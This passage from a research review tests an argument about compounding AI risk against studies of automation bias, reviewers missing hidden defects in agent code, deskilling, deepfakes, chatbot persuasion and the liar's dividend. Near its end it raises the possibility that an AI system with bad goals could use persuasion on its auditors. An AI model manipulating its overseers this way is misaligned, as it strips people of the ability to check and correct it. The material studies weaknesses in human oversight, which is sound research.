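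The market experiment also gives some evidence that current models still react alike, but it covers a narrow situation. Wang and Saxena cite a study by Ross and colleagues in which more capable models acted more alike in another simulated market, as the leaderboard results would suggest. But models still differ. Given two well-known false news reports from the past, the OpenAI model kept its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, nearly always because the report needed confirmation, while the other two models almost always sold. Mixing models can help in such cases if enough of them are cautious.

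### People, incentives and repair

No person supervised the agents in any of these networks. In a real company, somebody might have known that the data had not moved or asked why every agent was suddenly selling. Human supervisors could also make things worse by trusting a unanimous answer from ten copies of the same model.

The agents also had nothing at stake. In the simulated market, the owners of 400 DeepSeek agents lost about 5 percent of their holdings within an hour of the false headline. After a loss like that, real investors would have a strong reason to switch to a better product, the kind of market pressure Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. During a crash, however, their incentives could add to the selling, since an investor who expects everyone else's agents to sell will want to sell first.

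Most of the experiments also leave out error correction. In Baumann and Starnini's network, an agent that had shared a post could not withdraw it. Niu and colleagues asked each agent only once, so none could revise its answer. Because agents could not drop an error once they had adopted it, the results probably overstate how long errors last. Xie and colleagues did test a program that compares each claim in a message with a record of confirmed facts and sends contradictions back to the agent that made them. It kept the error out of the final result in at least 89 percent of runs. Their original teams did little to damp errors, but the designers could add this check without changing the agents or their connections.

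Step 5 of the argument requires that a system become worse at repairing itself as the damage grows. Only the simulated market had a feature like this. Its ordinary traders repaired the price by buying underpriced shares, but each sale moved the price further as trading became more turbulent, as happened in the real crash of 2010. When Wang and Saxena removed this effect, the false headline caused a crash in none of the runs with 200 agents, down from 93 percent. With 400 agents, the market still crashed in every run.

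## Studies of people who check AI work

The compounding argument assumes that human supervisors would not have saved those simulated traders and teams of agents, because people check AI less closely as it improves and takes on more work. Psychologists studied this problem in aviation long before chatbots existed. They call one part of it automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes how clinicians can accept wrong advice despite evidence against it, or fail to act because the system did not prompt them. Falling vigilance is a related problem. People are bad at spotting anything that rarely appears, such as a weapon in a suitcase, and a good AI system's mistakes are rare.

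### Do people check better systems less?

Checking takes effort, so it can be sensible to check less when an AI system is usually right. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses this idea to model how a better system can lead to worse decisions. In a simplified version, suppose a recruiter always finds the right answer when she checks a system's advice, but she checks only if the system is wrong more than 20 percent of the time. If it is wrong 25 percent of the time, she checks everything and makes no mistakes, but if it is wrong 15 percent of the time, she checks nothing and repeats all its mistakes.

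He tested the model on 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 job applications on the applicants' mathematical ability, which he knew from an international survey of adult skills. Some recruiters had an AI assistant that was right 85 percent of the time, and others had one that was right 75 percent of the time. Both groups knew how accurate their assistant was. Recruiters with the worse assistant spent longer on each application and made somewhat better judgements, but the difference in judgement was statistically significant only on a scale that also took their confidence into account, not for plain yes-or-no decisions. Recruiters with either assistant did better than those with none.

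In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) used a simpler task, asking online workers to find a T among similar-looking Ls while a simulated AI system drew a box around any shape it identified as a T. Sometimes it boxed an L, a mistake workers could notice just by looking inside the box. When the system was right half the time, almost all workers noticed these mistakes, but significantly fewer did when it was right 95 percent of the time. The evidence is thin because each worker in the 95 percent group saw only two such mistakes. In a larger follow-up with systems between 70 and 90 percent accurate, the decline was not significant. Workers' overall accuracy rose as the system's did, because there were fewer mistakes to catch.

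When a system's error rate halves, fewer errors get through unless reviewers miss at least twice the share they did before. A reviewer who used to miss 20 percent of errors would have to miss 40 percent to cancel out the improvement. Dell'Acqua's recruiters may have become that much less careful, but Matzen's workers did not.

The other half of the claim concerns people having more work to check, which neither experiment tested. The nearest test is *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which medical experts judged tissue images with AI advice, sometimes under time pressure. They abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

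### Hidden defects in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people each supervise a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed an automatic test, and in two it passed the test but contained a hidden defect. One billing program, for example, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The participants knew that the test covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39 percent), close to the figure for tired reviewers in the earlier worked example.

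In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the code beyond the required test. But in 23 cases this checking was generic, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they failed to see what it meant. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) similarly found that people's confidence in their ability to verify AI answers was 32 percentage points above their actual ability.

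Programming knowledge helped participants fix hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent of them and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Visible failures may also have helped, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the true difference could easily be smaller.

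After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had done, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. Such feedback is a form of damping that many workplaces lack, because nobody can tell a reviewer about an error that nobody found. The experiment may also overstate how well reviewers perform because defects were common, appearing in four of the six tasks. On the other hand, one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort, and a programmer whose employer would lose money might have tried harder.

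### Doctors and wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put serious errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for those who received the unaltered advice. About 70 percent of each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Since no group worked without AI, the trial does not show whether the doctors given flawed advice would have done better with none.

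Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in an earlier experiment, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80 percent when the suggestion was right to 20 percent when it was wrong, and the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

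*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors notice that a system is breaking down. The researchers told 48 doctors and final-year medical students that an AI system for classifying heart sounds was 96 percent accurate, but its actual accuracy over four rounds was 90, 60, 50 and finally 0 percent. The participants' accuracy fell from 81 to 58 percent. Half of them recorded their own judgement before seeing the AI's, and those unaided judgements stayed about as accurate throughout, so the failing system was making their final judgements worse.

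Afterwards, only one participant in eight mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and just over a third said so when asked directly. Participants did overrule more than half of the recommendations in the last round, all of which were wrong. But their confidence in their own judgement fell before their trust in the AI did.

Planted errors make AI advice look worse than it usually is. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial of a working AI model, pathologists became more accurate overall, and adopting the model's errors did harm in only 12 readings, or 0.2 percent. But that percentage is a share of all readings, including those in which the model was right, so it is weak evidence of how well pathologists resist wrong advice. People could also be less vigilant with a working model than in a trial with planted errors,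 because frequent mistakes keep them alert.

A trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that doctors copied a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish their notes from those of doctors who had worked without the chatbot. This is reassuring about automation bias, but the result would be the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

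### When people and AI do better together

A reviewer can also do harm by overruling good advice. Suppose an AI system is right in a share a of cases. The reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and replaces a share s of its right answers with wrong ones. Together they beat the system alone if

(1 − a) × c is greater than a × s

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources. The doctors' accuracy rose from 71 to 83 percent. They corrected 110 of their mistakes and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

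The published counts also imply that CORA alone was right in 87.5 percent of cases, so the doctors would have scored higher by always accepting its answer. They reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, but a wrong one in 67 of the 644 where it was right. Slightly more of their errors therefore came from trusting CORA too little (67) than from trusting it too much (61).

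The more accurate the system, the harder it is for a doctor to improve on its answers. A doctor who corrects a third of CORA's errors can change almost 5 percent of its right answers to wrong ones before she adds more mistakes than she removes. With a system that is right 95 percent of the time, the limit is below 2 percent. The formula counts all mistakes equally, but a hospital might accept several needless biopsies to catch one cancer that the AI missed.

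Other studies show the same pattern. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people used an AI model to help them tell lies from honest statements. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model alone scored 0.90 and people who saw its predictions scored 0.76. In medicine, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no clear benefit from giving doctors GPT-4. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises this literature, two later trials found that doctors performed better with AI, but neither showed that doctors using AI reliably beat AI alone.

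Matzen's workers are a rare case of people and AI together doing better than either alone. One group used a system that was right only half the time. Workers in that group who estimated its accuracy correctly were right in about 92 percent of cases, and those who overestimated it were right in about 83 percent. In the earlier experiment, workers without AI were right 80 percent of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, since Matzen and colleagues recruited workers with better records for the second experiment. The result is still surprising, because *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier research in which systems less than about 70 to 75 percent reliable could leave people worse off than no system.

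The ease of checking probably explains much of the difference. Anyone can quickly see whether a box contains a T, but a heart murmur is harder to verify. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Errors of omission are hard to catch even in simple tasks. When the system failed to mark a T, Matzen's workers were less likely to find it than people who had no AI. An agent's report that it found no problems is therefore harder to check than a list of the problems it found.

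Reviewers also need to know the subject themselves. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice best, and the advanced programmers found the most defects. In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters did better with a worse assistant than with a better one, and experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference. But when the assistant was perfect, experienced recruiters did worse than beginners because they kept overruling it.

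### Aids for reviewers

A popular remedy for automation bias is to make people form their own opinion before they see the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues tested this and found that it did not help. In the final round, participants who judged each heart sound first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the recommendation first. The first group had chosen an answer, often the right one, and then changed it.

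A warning about specific cases worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's score on a standard test, along with a traffic-light signal and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, though the true benefit could plausibly be from 1 to 14 points.

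Three AI models from different families supplied the ratings behind the traffic light, so the study in effect tested AI checking AI for a person. Planted errors are a fairly easy test for such a system, because ChatGPT had not made them itself and the other models were not particularly likely to share them.

Explanations can help or mislead, depending on their form. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each with AI advice in different formats. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

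Citations had mixed effects in Chanda's study. Doctors whose own answer was wrong accepted CORA's right answer 77 percent of the time if they thought a cited source supported it, and 34 percent of the time otherwise. But when they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in only 8 of 23 cases where a source seemed to support CORA, compared with 23 of 25 where none did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supporting citations at random. An error that a medical source appears to support is probably more convincing to begin with, so the citations may explain only part of the difference.

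### Losing the skill to check

Paying more attention will not help a reviewer catch errors if she no longer knows what to look for. The best-known evidence for such a loss of skill comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The medical news site HMP Global Learning Network reports that the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which doctors find at least one adenoma, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

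After AI was introduced, examinations were randomly assigned to use it or not, according to The Hospitalist, so doctors could not save it for their difficult patients. But patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after AI arrived, so other changes over those months, such as a different mix of patients or a heavier workload, might explain the fall. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warns in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* against concluding that AI alone was the cause. A stronger study would also have followed centres that did not introduce AI over the same six months.

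Even if AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that he suspected overreliance. Doctors used to a system that highlights growths may have looked less carefully without it, and that habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment for the AI company Anthropic on whether using AI affects how well people learn a new skill. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half had access to an AI assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions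 about debugging, the skill people most need to find errors in an agent's code.

The average conceals large differences in how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or verify their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
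| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Some participants who used AI therefore learned about as much as those without it. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the ones who asked about concepts may have been more eager to learn. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss of learning with agents, which do the work without requiring a person to think of a question. Their result fits Catalini and colleagues' worry about training juniors.

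Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and distinguished those who used AI alongside their own practice from those who used it as a substitute. The records suggest that major contests, which ban AI and supervise entrants in person, tend to admit the first group and exclude the second. Employers could use similar tests to find people who can still check an agent's work. But Yao did not assign programmers to these groups, and the more talented ones may have been those who kept practising.

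*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* covers a single session, and the colonoscopy study covers only six months. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why longer evidence is scarce. Controlled experiments can measure what people learn, but only on a small scale, while records of AI use cover many people but don't show what they could do unaided. Short trials can show that people miss errors now and that they learn less from some ways of using AI than from others. They cannot show whether reviewers get worse over ten years or, like Dissanayake's participants, learn where the system tends to fail. To find out, an employer could introduce AI in randomly chosen teams and test each year how well everyone works without it, including new recruits who have only done the job with AI.

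## Studies of synthetic media and public trust

Unlike the programmers and doctors in those experiments, people reading the news often don't know when they are looking at a machine's work. According to step 4 of the compounding argument, fakes and undetected failures will weaken their trust in evidence and institutions. They could believe a fake, come to doubt everything they see, or reject a genuine recording because the politician in it calls it a deepfake. Bales's worry about disinformation covers all three, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

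### An early experiment

In 2020, before ChatGPT was released, the political scientists Vaccari and Chadwick described a loop between fakes and distrust in *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*. In their account, fakes make people uncertain, which makes them distrustful and then cynical, and cynical people take less care over what they share.

They had tested part of this spiral with a video in which the comedian Jordan Peele, speaking through an AI-generated Barack Obama, calls Donald Trump an insulting name. A representative sample of 2,005 British adults watched either the full video, which reveals the impersonation, or one of two short clips that don't. When asked whether Obama had ever called Trump that name, 15 and 16 percent of the two clip groups said yes, compared with 17 percent of those who saw the full video. Leaving out the explanation therefore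 did not deceive more people, but it left more of them unsure. About 35 and 37 percent of the clip groups answered "I don't know", compared with 27.5 percent of those who saw the full video.

The next link, from uncertainty to distrust, was very weak. The clips raised the share of unsure participants by 8.5 percentage points, and unsure participants trusted news on social media 0.175 points less on a four-point scale. Multiplying the two gives an average loss of about 0.015 points. The clips had no other measurable effect on trust. Every participant saw a deepfake of some kind, so the experiment cannot separate harm done by the clips from good done by the explanation. Vaccari and Chadwick did not test the links to cynicism and careless sharing.

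### Believing a fake

More recent fakes can mislead people. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), 1,250 people in Britain read about a fictional hit-and-run. About 1,000 of them then watched an AI-generated witness on a podcast name a local politician as the driver. They were much more likely than the rest to think him guilty, and differences between the groups accounted for about a third of the variation in guilt scores. But the participants had no other evidence about who was driving. In a real case, the politician would have denied the claim and reporters would have inspected his car.

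An unconvincing fake can also mislead people. In *Beyond Credibility*, an experiment with 802 people, participants saw a politician deliver the same false message in a deepfake, a crudely edited video or a clip with a false context. They rated the deepfake and the crude edit low in credibility, but both still left them with a false belief. The deepfake also worsened their opinion of the politician.

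It is less clear how much AI adds to older methods of deception, since the crude edit misled people too. In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) tested false text, AI-generated still images and real videos taken out of context on 982 Americans, covering the war in Ukraine and the missing airliner MH370. The visual material was not consistently more credible than text. The out-of-context videos were more credible only on Ukraine, and making them required no AI. However, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a review of AI security threats, cites a study of 27,000 people in 27 countries who found AI-generated fake news more believable and were more willing to share it.

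Outside experiments, people's politics may affect whether they believe a fake more than its quality does. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines replies to a recording that an Israeli news presenter posted in March 2024. In it, the head of Sudan's army appeared to discuss an attack on civilians with his deputy chief of operations. Investigators found that the recording was AI-generated. Most commenters distrusted it, but only about 10 percent of comments mentioned AI. People mainly rejected it because it clashed with their political views, and some who thought it was real explained it away. Judging recordings this way gives people some protection against fakes, but probably not against those that fit their views.

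### Persuasion by conversation

A chatbot can change people's minds without imitating anyone. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Talking to a model changed opinions 41 to 52 percent more than reading a short persuasive message that a model had written.

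The most persuasive models made the most factual claims. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many commentators fear, added less than one point. Extra training for persuasion helped more. With it, a small, publicly downloadable model rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of a much larger commercial model from 2024.

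This persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. When a 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with all the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. The false claims seem to have been a by-product, since telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

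*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a later series of experiments that compared AI with expert human persuaders. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still shifted opinions 4.6 points more than they did. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

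Participants were in much the same position as the overloaded reviewers in step 2. Without limits, AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and participants had little chance to check them as they went. They were also bad at sensing which partners were unreliable. Their suspicion that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were false. Because participants trusted too much, this is poor evidence for step 4, which predicts too little trust.

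Most of the effect also wore off. Among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### How many people do the fakes reach?

AI can produce far more material than people want. The music streaming service Deezer reported in October 2026 that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, but that these drew only 1 to 3 percent of streams. Deezer labels such tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, which probably helps keep that share low. Politics is different from music, but political fakes also have to compete for attention.

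The average change of opinion in a country is roughly the share of people reached multiplied by the change in each of them. Suppose a campaign persuades one voter in a thousand to talk to its chatbot for 14 minutes, the typical length in the 2026 experiments. If each of these voters moves by 12.9 points, average opinion moves by about 0.013 points, of which about 0.002 remain some months later. To move the average by one point on election day, the campaign would need to have such conversations with about 8 percent of voters shortly beforehand.

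Most people will not discuss tax policy with a stranger's chatbot unless someone pays them, so few campaigns could influence opinion this way. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to AI companies' chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies could influence opinion by deciding which positions their models will argue for. People who already have an audience may therefore be a bigger concern than those who can produce the most fakes.

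Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue that fears about AI's effect on elections are overstated. Older evidence supports them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2017 study by Allcott and Gentzkow to argue that fake news mostly reaches people who already agree with it and has little effect on them. *Echoes of Doubt*, a paper on AI literacy, notes that people come across misinformation less often than is commonly assumed.

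A 2026 article in *Science* takes the opposite view and warns about coordinated AI personas, which are fake accounts that act together. Watts's threshold model suggests why these might succeed where single fakes fail. Someone who ignores one stranger's opinion may change her mind when twenty apparently unconnected people share it, and one operator could run all twenty accounts. Evidence about separate fake stories is of little use in judging this danger. To measure it, researchers would need to know how many of a voter's contacts are fake and how many contacts must share an opinion before she changes her mind.

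The effect of synthetic media on real elections is hard to measure. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports documented AI interference in several countries in 2024, but evidence of interference does not show that it worked. In September 2023, shortly before Slovakia's election, an audio clip spread online in which the politician Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. Nobody can rerun the election without the clip, so its effect on the result remains a guess.

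### Doubting everything

Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of general distrust with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German daily, and reported it in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*. In early 2025, 17,199 of the newspaper's readers took one of two quizzes. One asked them to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones, and the other asked where some real pictures had been taken. Readers got only 28 percent of the answers right in the AI quiz and 88 percent in the other, so the first group had just seen how easily AI could fool them.

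These readers became more worried about misinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). Their trust in news fell much less, by about 0.05 standard deviations, although Campante and colleagues reported 0.1 in an earlier version of the paper. Trust fell for all six outlets and platforms in the survey, including the readers' own newspaper.

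Yet over the next three days they visited the newspaper's site about 2.5 percent more often than the other group did. The difference faded within a couple of weeks, but five months later about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions. Campante and colleagues explain that when all sources get worse, a source that can still check its pictures becomes more valuable, even to readers who trust it slightly less than before. This is damping, because distrust led people to a better source.

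But about 94 percent of the participants already subscribed to the newspaper, and the quiz increased visits only among heavy readers. People who get all their news from short videos have no such newspaper to fall back on, and the same shock might make them give up on news. The effect on attitudes may also be temporary. A February 2026 survey of a different sample of 1,683 people found no detectable effect on worry or trust.

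### Dismissing genuine evidence

The best evidence on the liar's dividend comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024). Its five experiments presented over 15,000 American adults with real scandals in which politicians had made offensive remarks. Some participants then read a made-up statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. One version stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents.

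When participants had read about the scandal, both versions raised support for the politician compared with saying nothing, even among supporters of the other party. The increases were 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations, which political psychologists consider a medium-sized effect. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent.

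When participants had watched the scandal on video, the lie had an effect in only one of four tests, which used the version that blamed opponents and took place just after the 2022 elections. The lie therefore worked least well against video, even though deepfakes were expected to make it most useful there.

It is also unclear how much liars gain from the existence of fakes. In one of their experiments, Schiff and colleagues compared the claim of misinformation with an apology and with a plain denial, which politicians used long before they could blame AI. The claim worked better than the apology, but its advantage over the denial was small enough to be due to chance. In another experiment, the claim brought only a small gain, which disappeared when a fact-check rejected the claim.

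These experiments all took place in 2021 and 2022, before video generators became widely available, so the result for video may be out of date. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, tested video again in early 2024. They showed 182 people, mostly German students, a genuine video of an American politician slurring a speech, along with the claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read the deepfake claim rated one politician's leadership at 4.4 and the other's at 4.1, while those who read the apology rated both at 3.0.

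This large difference overstates how much politicians gain by lying about a video, because the lie is compared with an apology, which admits being drunk at work. Only about a sixth of the difference came from participants thinking the video was fake. The rest may mainly show that confessing hurts politicians. Comparing the lie with silence, as the American experiments did, would be more informative.

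Neither team found that one false claim of fakery damaged trust in the media when they measured it directly, except that Schiff and colleagues found slightly lower trust after the false claim than after an apology. They suggest that an apology may raise trust by confirming that the reporters were right. A politician can therefore benefit from doubt about one story without making the public more doubtful in general. Years of such claims could have a different effect, which a ten-minute survey cannot measure.

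*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper about the International Criminal Court, describes a hypothetical commander who claims that a recording of his unlawful order is a voice clone. The claim can help him procedurally even if the judges reject it. For example, the trial may have to wait while the prosecution finds experts and traces the file's history. This is one of the clearer ways synthetic media could slow down an institution that corrects wrongs, as step 5 requires, but the paper makes a legal argument and does not count delayed trials.

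Doubt about whether media is real can also harm honest people. During the 2026 Iran war, so many AI-generated videos circulated that people mistook genuine ones for fakes, including one from the Israeli prime minister, according to the encyclopedia article *Liar's dividend*.

### Has AI lowered trust in the news?

Repeated surveys can show whether trust is falling, but not easily why. The experiments on the liar's dividend provide a small example. Among participants who read about a scandal but saw no response from the politician, 28 percent said they trusted the media in February 2021, and 23 percent did when researchers repeated the experiment in November 2022. Over the same period, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 percent.

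The five-point drop in trust in the media does not show that learning about deepfakes reduced trust, because the two samples came from different survey platforms and the second survey followed a bitter election campaign. In another of the experiments, in spring 2021, the figure was 33 percent. Trust had therefore risen five points within a few months, with no obvious contribution from AI. ChatGPT was not released until the end of November 2022.

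Longer surveys have the same problem on a larger scale. Trust in news was already declining around the world when Vaccari and Chadwick ran their experiment, so a continued decline after 2022 does not show what AI contributed. Wars, elections, a pandemic and politicians who attack journalists also affect people's answers. A more convincing study would follow the same people for years and compare those who encountered many fakes with similar people who encountered few. Even then, people who distrust the news may spend more time in places where fakes circulate, so distrust could lead to exposure rather than result from it.

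The experiment in Germany avoids this problem because it assigned participants to quizzes at random. It shows that awareness of AI fakes can lower trust, though only slightly and perhaps only temporarily. It does not establish how encountering fakes every day affects people.

### Labels and signatures

The European Union's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. This assumes that viewers will disregard a video once they know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this with a video in which a fictional official, filmed secretly, confesses to taking a bribe. They made a genuine version with an actor and a deepfake version with another man's face. In a third version, noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession.

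The table shows how guilty participants thought the official was in the second of three experiments, on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes). The general warning mentioned only that deepfakes exist, while the specific one said that this video was a deepfake.

| Warning before the video | Deepfake confession | Genuine confession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General | 0.73 | 1.49 |
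| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 |

People who could not hear the confession gave an average of −0.29. The specific warning therefore removed about three fifths of the deepfake's effect. Even participants who believed the warning were influenced by the video. Clark and Lewandowsky caution that the invented story may have confused people about what counted as evidence. Participants shown a fake confession in a made-up case may reasonably have suspected that it was included for a reason.

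The right-hand column bears more directly on step 4. The general warning also weakened belief in the genuine confession, making participants more cautious about both videos without helping them tell the two apart. When the researchers falsely labelled the genuine video a deepfake, belief in the confession fell even further. A similar fall in their third experiment was smaller and may have been due to chance. If false labels do work, getting a platform to label a real video a deepfake would be an efficient way for a guilty official to exploit the liar's dividend.

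Spearing and colleagues also found that a specific warning reduced the effect of their AI-generated witness but did not eliminate it. British participants believed the witness more when she spoke with an Indian accent than with a British one, possibly because people notice the flaws in an artificial voice more easily when they know the accent well. The warning worked about equally well with both accents. The researchers had expected a foreign accent to make the witness less credible and the warning more effective.

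Another approach is to mark genuine recordings instead of fakes, for example with a digital signature that a camera adds to each file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* analyses the liar's dividend by defining a politician's deniability as one minus the probability that a recording is genuine, given what the public knows about it. Signatures remove deniability for signed recordings but increase it for unsigned ones.

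Suppose 1,000 damaging recordings appear, 100 of them fake, and nobody can forge a signature. If no recordings are signed, a politician can point out that any given one has a 10 percent chance of being fake. If cameras sign 720 of the 900 genuine recordings, a politician can't credibly call those fake, but 180 genuine recordings remain unsigned alongside the 100 fakes, so an unsigned recording has a 36 percent chance of being fake. If cameras sign all but 45 of the genuine recordings, that chance rises to 69 percent.

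The analysis treats this as a penalty for not signing, which should encourage people to sign. That is reasonable for a television station, but a bystander who films a beating on an old phone, or a whistleblower who removes a signature that might identify her, would face the same penalty without much choice. The calculation also assumes that viewers weigh evidence sensibly, and the experiments with warnings suggest that many don't.

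### From distrust to weaker oversight

Step 5 also depends on people with less trust becoming worse at finding and repairing AI failures. None of these experiments measured that effect. They recorded opinions of politicians, trust in the media, donations to charity and visits to a newspaper's website, but no participants checked an AI system's work or decided how to regulate one.

The German result is the closest, and it points towards damping, since readers who were more worried turned to a more careful source. Distrust might help a code reviewer in the same way, because someone who has just failed to spot three AI-generated pictures may look harder at an agent's code. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving the picture quiz to half of a group of programmers and counting the hidden defects each half finds.

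Hackenburg and colleagues raise a different possibility, that an AI system with bad goals could use its persuasive abilities on its auditors. Oversight would then fail because the auditors trusted the system too much, rather than because the public had become more suspicious.

Distrust seems more likely to do harm where oversight depends on people believing each other. If a safety agency publishes a recording of a dangerous AI failure, it needs the public to accept that the recording is real, and the company responsible has a reason to call it fake. Researchers could test this by repeating the liar's dividend experiment with an AI company in place of the politician, ideally also asking participants whether the company should have to withdraw its product.

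## What data from deployed systems show

Most of the experiments so far used settings designed by researchers, often with planted errors and little at stake. Company figures, surveys and outside reviews of AI developers cover real work, where a missed error can cost money. These sources are most useful for steps 1 to 3 of the compounding argument, because companies can count code more easily than they can measure lost trust. Many of the figures come from companies that sell AI.

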